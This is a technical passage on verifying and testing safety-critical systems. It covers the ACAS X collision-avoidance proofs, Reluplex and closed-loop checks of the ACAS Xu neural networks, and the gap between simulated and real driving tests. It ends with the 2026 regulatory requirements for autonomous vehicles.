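Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, derived a formula for when an advisory is safe, proved the formula correct, and compared it with the ACAS X table, rather than trying to prove the whole program safe.

Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and the pilot reacts at once. The model requires an upward acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. At that minimum, the aircraft reaches the target rate in 3.1 seconds and climbs 39 feet in that time. After t seconds, it has climbed at least 25t − 39 feet, so it passes 100 feet within 5.6 seconds. If the other aircraft is flying level at the original altitude and takes longer than 5.6 seconds to come within 500 feet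 horizontally, the advisory is safe.

The general formula covers other speeds, altitudes and advisories. It also allows for a response delay, during which the pilot may accelerate in the worst direction. Jeannin and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that no near-collision can occur in their model if every advisory satisfies the formula.

They wrote the formula in two ways. The first refers to every future moment of the flight, which makes the proof simpler but the check too slow for a real aircraft (*Refactoring-as-Propositions*, 2026). The second divides the situations into cases that a computer can check with plain arithmetic. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the proof took hundreds of hours of human work and presents a method that derives the second version automatically.

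Jeannin and colleagues checked the advisory at all 648,591,384,375 grid points of the table in run 13, a development version of ACAS Xa. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advisory broke the formula and another advisory would have satisfied it. For a 3-second response delay, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of the points. The remaining 97.7% include points where no advisory satisfies the formula, so not all of them are safe.

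In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. An intruder 1,200 feet above it is descending at the same rate, and they will pass each other in 22 seconds. If both keep their vertical speeds, they will cross in altitude and be about 1,000 feet apart when they pass. But the table advises the pilot not to climb. If the pilot levels off at once, the aircraft gains only 155 feet while the intruder descends 1,111, and they pass 67 feet apart. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would pass, and the developers began to improve that part of the system.

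### Advice that can still be corrected

Most of the 15 billion counterexamples are less serious than this one. The formula requires an advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever, but ACAS X can change its advice every second. It often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if necessary.

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore proved a second formula, which accepts an advisory if a later one can still prevent a near-collision. They tried 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration. Each combination gave about 15 billion counterexamples under the stricter formula and between 32 million and 899 million under the new one. The calculation took about eight days on a 480-core cluster.

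In one of the remaining counterexamples, an aircraft descends at 2,000 feet per minute while an intruder 300 feet above it descends at 3,000. The table advises maintaining the descent. A stronger advisory would take effect too late, because the fastest descent ACAS X can request is 2,500 feet per minute, and the intruder would still catch up. An initial advisory to climb would have prevented the near-collision.

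The percentage of counterexamples depends on which points one counts. In the 2016 paper, the check with the stricter formula covered only the 196 billion points at which no earlier advisory was active. The roughly 15 billion counterexamples are nearly 8% of those points. Both percentages are shares of grid points, not probabilities of failure.

The proof assumes exact knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. It also assumes that neither aircraft turns, and that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed and has no collision avoidance system. The comparison leaves out the online costs and all points between grid points, where ACAS X interpolates the scores. An advisory can score best in the middle of a grid cell without scoring best at any corner. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. *Formally Verified Next-generation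 Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) later treated the encounter as a game in which the intruder may also manoeuvre.

### The neural-network prototype

ACAS Xu is the variant for unmanned aircraft, and it can also advise turns. An early table for these turns took up more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude.

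*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of these networks. A ReLU neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero, so 300 of them allow up to 2^300 combinations of cases. The Reluplex solver starts with a standard method for linear constraints and temporarily lets a neuron's output differ from the value its input requires. It then repairs these mismatches one by one, and splits a neuron into its two cases only after repairing it five times.

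The researchers checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on many. One property is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead in a specified region, and Reluplex proved it for all 42 networks tested. Reluplex reached its time limit on another property. A third allowed only "clear of conflict" or a weak left turn, and Reluplex found an input for which a network advised something else. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle make a proof wrong.

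These properties concern one output at a time, and avoiding a collision depends on a whole series of turns. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop. They rounded the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds to a grid before passing them to the networks, so that they could find a network's output for a whole cell by running it once. Then they worked backwards from every possible near-collision:

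1. Compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the last turn command.
2. Keep only the cells in which a network really gives that command.
3. Repeat until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

If no chain reaches that distance, the rounded system is safe. When one did, Bak and Tran made the grid finer and tried again, until they found cases in which the aircraft also collided using the original networks, without rounding.

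Bak and Tran deliberately made the conditions easy by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that turns at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. These assumptions would weaken a proof of safety, but they strengthen a counterexample because noise or a slow response cannot explain the failure. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they proved the rounded system safe, although they checked for collisions only once per second. The failures concern an early set of networks, not the score tables in the accepted version for airliners.

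### Flight tests

The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests during development. The encounters were not random, because the test pilots had to keep a safe distance at all times. Even if they had been, 279 runs without a near-collision would only have bounded the failure probability at about 1.1%, some 30 times the SAVAL rate. Katz and colleagues explain that the team used the data to check and improve its simulation tools. The flights also produced pilot feedback about the alerts and revealed several performance problems.

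In an operational evaluation, pilots flew with ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months, flying as an airline would and responding to whatever traffic they met instead of scripted encounters. The evaluation led to changes to the traffic alert logic and the trackers. Traffic alerts are the early warnings that precede an advisory, and the trackers estimate the other aircraft's position and speed from sensor data.

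### What each method added

The methods examined different versions of ACAS X and made different assumptions.

| Method | Version | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | ACAS Xa 0.10.3 | Encounters follow the models |
| Stress testing | ACAS Xa run 13 | Noiseless sensors, exact compliance after a delay |
| Differential stress testing | ACAS Xa run 15 (0.10.3), TCAS 7.1 | The same |
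| Proof and table check | Score table of ACAS Xa run 13 | Exact positions, no turns, intruder without a system |
| Reluplex | 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu | Single outputs, no aircraft motion |
| Closed-loop analysis | The same kind of networks | Exact positions, instant turns, straight-flying intruder |
| Flight tests | ACAS Xa in development | Scripted encounters, then ordinary traffic |

Several of the most striking failures were already known. The ACAS X team had independently found a do-not-climb fault of the kind described above through simulation. Simulations had also shown the discrepancy that Reluplex found in one of the networks, and the developers already knew about the problem with three aircraft. In these cases, the newer methods confirmed a fault or gave a concrete example of it.

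Only random simulation measured how often near-collisions happen and how much ACAS Xa improves on TCAS. Differential stress testing found specific encounters in which TCAS does better, which an average cannot reveal. The stress tests also covered turning aircraft and encounters between three aircraft, both of which the table check excluded.

The table check found hundreds of millions of grid points where the advice could not be corrected later, although a safe alternative existed. A search from a few thousand starts could not have examined them all. The closed-loop analysis of the neural prototype found collisions that proofs about single outputs could not rule out.

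The nine-month evaluation led to changes in parts of the system that the stress tests and the table check had simplified. Lee and colleagues' simulator left out the effect of traffic alerts on pilots and gave the trackers noiseless measurements, and the table check bypassed the trackers.

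## Whether simulated results hold for the real machine, and what regulators accept

Searches, failure estimates and proofs all use a model of the machine, as they did for ACAS X, so their results may not hold for the machine itself. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead. It creates *false confidence* if a controller passes a test in simulation but fails it in reality, and a *false alarm* if the reverse happens.

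### Four errors and their direction

A tester can be wrong about the physics, the input range, the operating distribution or the requirement. The physics could be wrong in the earlier proof that a lane-keeping car stays within 1 metre of the centre, which assumed that the controller removes 10% of the car's distance from the centre at each step. If worn steering parts reduce this to 4% in the real car, full wind pushes a car that starts at the centre more than 1 metre away in 40 steps. The proof is still valid under its assumption, but it makes the real car look safer than it is.

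If the real steering instead removed 20% of the car's distance from the centre at each step, steady wind would push the car only 0.25 metres off centre. The simulated car breaks a 0.4-metre limit after 16 steps of full wind, but the real one would never break it, so the counterexample is a false alarm and the model makes the controller look less safe than it is.

An input range that is too narrow hides failures. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Its guidance units ran software from Ariane 4, which stored a value related to horizontal speed in 16 bits. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast, so the value became too large to store and both units shut down. The inquiry board found that the supplier had never tested the units on Ariane 5's trajectory, because their specification did not include it. The system-level simulations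 had used a software stand-in for the units. A range that is too wide produces unrealistic failures, such as when a search breaks a gear rule by fully pressing the accelerator and brake at the same time.

If the assumed operating distribution is wrong, proofs and counterexamples still hold, because neither depends on how often an input occurs, but a failure probability can be badly wrong. The landing drone in an earlier example failed in gusts above 30 metres per second, which were rare because gusts averaged 2. If gusts at the real site average 4, such a gust is about 1,800 times as likely, with a chance of 0.055% per landing, so the original estimate greatly understates the risk from strong gusts. It slightly overstates the risk from the narrow failing band just above 2 metres per second, because the chance of a gust in that band falls from 0.7% to 0.6%.

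A controller can meet a wrong requirement and still behave in a way nobody wants. The lane-keeping proof shows that the middle of the car stays within 1 metre of the middle of the lane. But if the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 1.8, the car's side reaches the line when the car is only 0.85 metres off centre. The controller could therefore meet its requirement with 15 centimetres of the car in the next lane. A requirement can also be too strict. The first safety formula for ACAS X left out later corrections, which made the advice look less safe than it was.

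### The same tests on a real car

Measuring how often verdicts differ requires matching tests in simulation and on a real machine. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran such tests in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, using a small car on indoor tracks and simulated copies of the car and tracks. They tested two driving programs. One is a neural network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. They trained it on about 180,000 images from the real track. The other has separate modules that find obstacles with a depth sensor, plan a path around them and follow it.

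Two other setups fell between full simulation and fully real tests. In one, the real car drove while its program received simulated sensor data. In the other, called *mixed reality*, the program received real sensor data with virtual objects added. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the track. The hard layout has one obstacle on a bend and another just after it.

| Test | Fully real | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
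|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard layout, camera network | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard layout, modular program | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, camera network | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| New room, modular program | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

On the hard layout, the simulator showed failures of the camera network that did not occur in reality, and it missed real failures of the modular program. In the new room, it missed every failure of the camera network, probably because its scenery did not reproduce the unfamiliar surroundings that made the network fail. On an easier layout, with both obstacles on straight sections, all runs passed in every set-up.

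The researchers then gave the modular program the exact positions of the obstacles, so it no longer had to detect them. All eight real runs and all eight simulated runs on the hard layout passed. So the simulation had missed the failures because its depth sensor worked better than the real one.

These are small samples. If real and simulated runs of the modular program were equally likely to fail, all four failures would fall in the same group of eight by chance about 8% of the time. For the camera network's split of 0 to 5, the figure is 0.8%. The runs in each row all use the same layout, so the experiment cannot show how often verdicts would differ across many layouts, let alone for full-size cars.

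The simulated car also turned more tightly than the real one. At the steering angles tested, its average turning radius was 0.98 metres in both directions, while the real car's was 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 to the left. The researchers suspect that the simulator was calibrated on right turns. A search in this simulator could therefore record a pass on a left-hand bend that is too tight for the real car.

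Drone tests also show mixed results. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes SaFUZZ, a tool that looks for faults in how small drones change flight modes. Field tests reproduced four of six faults found in the simulator. The other two reflected differences in how the simulator and the real drone handled virtual boundaries and emergencies. Because there were only six faults, the 95% confidence interval for the share that reappears on a real drone is wide, from 22% to 96%. Repeating simulated failures on a real drone can reveal false alarms but not failures the simulator missed, so a tester also has to fly some tests that passed in simulation.

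*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test driving systems, reports that engineers judged a simulator by what it was used to test. A simulator may be good enough for testing planning but unsuitable for testing cameras or hardware timing. The small-car experiment supports this view, because its simulator gave correct results for planning once detection no longer mattered.

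Few studies trace an error from the sensor through to its effect on safety. The 2026 review sorts measurements into sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Only three of its 235 studies used all four.

### Tests with more than one verdict

In many simulators, the same input can produce different runs, though earlier sections mostly assumed it couldn't. According to *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), parts of a drone's software and of its simulator are random, so a test can pass in one run and fail in the next, or the drone can take a different path around the obstacles. Researchers call such a test *flaky*. Flaky results are most common in borderline cases, which are the ones a falsification tool looks for.

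If an input causes a failure in 20% of its runs, a single run misses the failure 80% of the time, while ten runs have an 89% chance of catching it at least once. But at ten runs per input, 1,500 runs cover only 150 inputs.

Randomness also biases a guided search. A search that keeps the lowest-scoring input tends to keep one that had an unusually bad run, so the recorded robustness value is too low. The tester should run the chosen input repeatedly and report the share of runs that fail. More repetitions make that share more precise, but the 2026 review points out that they don't correct a systematic error in the model.

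Test results can also depend on the simulator. The review cites studies in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. Testers can look for failures across several simulators, as the tool MultiSim does, because a failure that appears in all of them is less likely to come from a quirk of one. However, simulators can share a mistake, such as an inaccurate tyre model, and the review warns that agreement between them does not imply that they match real driving.

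### Measuring the distance between model and machine

In *conformance testing*, engineers give the model and the machine the same inputs and measure how much their outputs differ. If the difference never exceeds ε and the requirement uses simple margins, the robustness values also differ by at most ε, as they do for two neighbouring runs of one model. The real machine therefore passes if the simulated margin is above ε and fails if it is below −ε, but anything in between is unresolved. If the transmission model predicted a real car's speed to within 1 mile per hour, the two AT1 drives with margins of about +0.4 and −0.2 would be unresolved.

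A strict comparison at each moment can exaggerate harmless delays. If a car travelling at 20 metres per second starts to brake a tenth of a second late, its position is soon 2 metres off, even though the braking curves are otherwise identical. Engineers can therefore allow small shifts in time as well as in value, but they must then also tighten the time limits in the requirement.

ε is hard to know for inputs that nobody has tried on the machine. The 2026 review suggests applying conformal prediction to pairs of real and simulated tests. After 99 pairs, the probability that the next pair differs by more than any earlier pair is at most 1%. As before, this bound does not cover inputs that a search selected, so any counterexample that matters needs its own test on the machine, if that is safe.

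Paired tests can also improve an estimate of average performance. *Control variates*, a standard statistical technique that the review reports in a method called Sim2Val, combine a few real tests with many simulated ones:

estimate = R + c · (S_all − S_paired)

R is the average result of the real tests, S_paired is the simulator's average on the same tests, and S_all is its average on a much larger set. If the real tests were harder than usual, the gap between S_paired and S_all shows this, and the formula corrects for it. With the best choice of c and enough simulations, the variance falls to 1 − r² times its original value, where r is the correlation between real and simulated results. 100 real tests are then as informative as about 526 without the simulator if r = 0.9, but only about 110 if r = 0.3.

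The simulator can be wrong on average, because constant errors cancel in the bracket, but its results must rise and fall with the real ones. This is hard to establish for rare failures, because if none of the 100 real tests fails, the tester cannot calculate r or c from them.

### Searching over errors in the model

A tester can also treat the model's errors as something to search. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a system by parameters δ, such as mass and motor force, with expected values δ₀. They look for the smallest change that allows a failure:

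minimise ‖δ − δ₀‖, subject to some run of the system with parameters δ violating the requirement

The method has two layers. The upper layer proposes a deviation δ. The lower layer runs an ordinary falsification search on the changed system and returns the lowest robustness value it finds, which guides the next proposal. In one example, a controller balances a pole on a 1-kilogram cart by pushing the cart with a force of 10 newtons. The pole falls when the force is 20 newtons, but a doubled force is an extreme error, and an engineer would rather know whether 11 newtons is already too much.

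The lane-keeping controller can be modelled as x′ = a·x + 0.1w, where a is expected to be 0.9. In full wind, a car at the 1-metre limit moves to a + 0.05, so it stays within the limit as long as a is at most 0.95. The steering correction can therefore fall by up to half, from 10% to 5% per step. A proof can include this tolerance by letting a take any value from 0.85 to 0.95, since the largest value gives 0.95 · 1 + 0.05 = 1, which is still within the limit.

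For systems too complicated for such a calculation, the search gives a weaker result. A failure at 12 newtons shows that the controller's tolerance is less than 2 newtons, but if the lower layer finds no failure at 11, it may have missed one. The search also needs many runs, since testing 50 deviations with 1,500 runs each takes 75,000.

The tester also chooses how to define "smallest". Zhang and colleagues prefer small deviations because they expect them to be more likely in practice, but a distance that mixes kilograms and newtons depends on the units. Dividing each change by that parameter's typical variation between machines would give a better guide to likelihood. The search covers only errors that someone has turned into a parameter. If the model leaves out tyre temperature, varying mass or force will not show the effects of a hot tyre.

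### After an update and on the road

A new version of the simulator can make older comparisons with the machine obsolete, just as a new version of the controller restarts the count of failure-free runs. Engineers can rerun every stored counterexample after each change, which takes little computing time and shows whether known faults have returned. But a repair aimed at one input may leave nearby inputs failing.

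How much physical testing to repeat after a change is an open question. The 2026 review notes that retraining a driving system or replacing a sensor model may invalidate some evidence and leave the rest usable. It recommends comparing partial with full re-testing after controlled changes, to measure how much effort partial re-testing saves and how many wrong verdicts it misses.

Monitoring cars in use can reveal situations that testing before deployment missed, but sometimes only after a collision. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle across two lanes, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. The company tested a fix, finished installing it in January 2024 and then recalled the earlier software.

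A monitor can raise an alarm earlier if it checks the assumptions behind the tests as well as their outcome. The lane-keeping car could estimate a from its recorded steering responses and warn the driver before it reaches 0.95. Zhang and colleagues propose using the deviations they find for this kind of monitoring. General-purpose monitors, which compare incoming data with the data from testing, are less specific. According to the review, incoming data can change without affecting any verdict, while a small but dangerous change may be barely detectable.

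### What approval bodies ask for

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved regulations for fully autonomous driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations on the subject. There are two texts because countries belong to different agreements.

The United States belongs to the agreement behind Global Technical Regulation No. 26. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each member country is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of such a regulation into its own law. A country can decline if it gives notice and a reason. The regulation therefore does not bind manufacturers until a country adopts it.

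UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to an agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object in that time. It was therefore still a draft in early December 2026, and it can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

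Both texts centre on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. According to a UN session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on this argument, the manufacturer's safety management and reports from vehicles in use than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The law firm Sidley likewise notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft global regulation sets no single performance figure.

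Simulation is one of three accepted sources of evidence, alongside test tracks and real roads. *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by London, an engineer at rFpro, which sells software for such simulation, describes what the draft global regulation requires. Manufacturers have to document their simulator's scope, assumptions, limits and sources of uncertainty, estimate its numerical errors, and explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. The draft sets no fixed level of accuracy but requires quality in proportion to the risk. A manufacturer could satisfy the documentation rule with a crude simulator if it justified using one.

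Regulation No. 185 also requires the manufacturer to explain how it chose its tests. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs. The manufacturer must generate scenarios with data-driven, knowledge-driven and stochastic methods, use suitable techniques to explore the parameter space, and state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" by which it judges coverage. Guided search is one way to explore the parameter space, but these paragraphs require neither it nor a mathematical proof. The manufacturer sets the targets, which are for coverage and do not limit the failure probability. Real-world tests are among the sources that assessors must consider, so Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, goes too far in concluding that miles driven are not evidence.

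As with the coverage measures described earlier, tests can meet such targets and still miss the inputs that cause failures. Independently chosen tests would help. In April 2026, the engineering society SAE proposed letting assessors request tests of situations that the manufacturer had left out, with different starting conditions or parameter ranges (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Such requests would make it harder for a manufacturer to tune a system to its own list of scenarios.

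The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles include criteria for judging the results of virtual tests. The UN regulation on driver-assistance systems, which leave the driver responsible, has an annex on the credibility of such tests.

ISO 21448 (current edition 2022) is an international standard for hazards that arise without a hardware fault, for example when a working camera misreads a scene. It is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. Under the standard, developers define coverage criteria and measure coverage, according to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026). *SevDiff* (2026) notes that the standard treats this coverage as only part of a broader safety case. Developers set their own acceptance criteria and validation targets, which can be statistical. They may use guided search or formal proofs, but the standard requires neither.

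In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its machine learning guidance in 2024, covering systems that assist people or work with them, and a first proposal for rules in November 2025. Neither is binding. In the guidance, EASA asks developers to define the operating conditions, show that their data represent them, and quantify how well a trained model will perform on new data from the same conditions. This comes closer to a statistical bound than the UN rules do, but it concerns the trained model, and a model with good average accuracy can still be unsafe in a closed loop. EASA also accepts formal methods as one possible way to show that small changes in the input do not cause large changes in the model's output.
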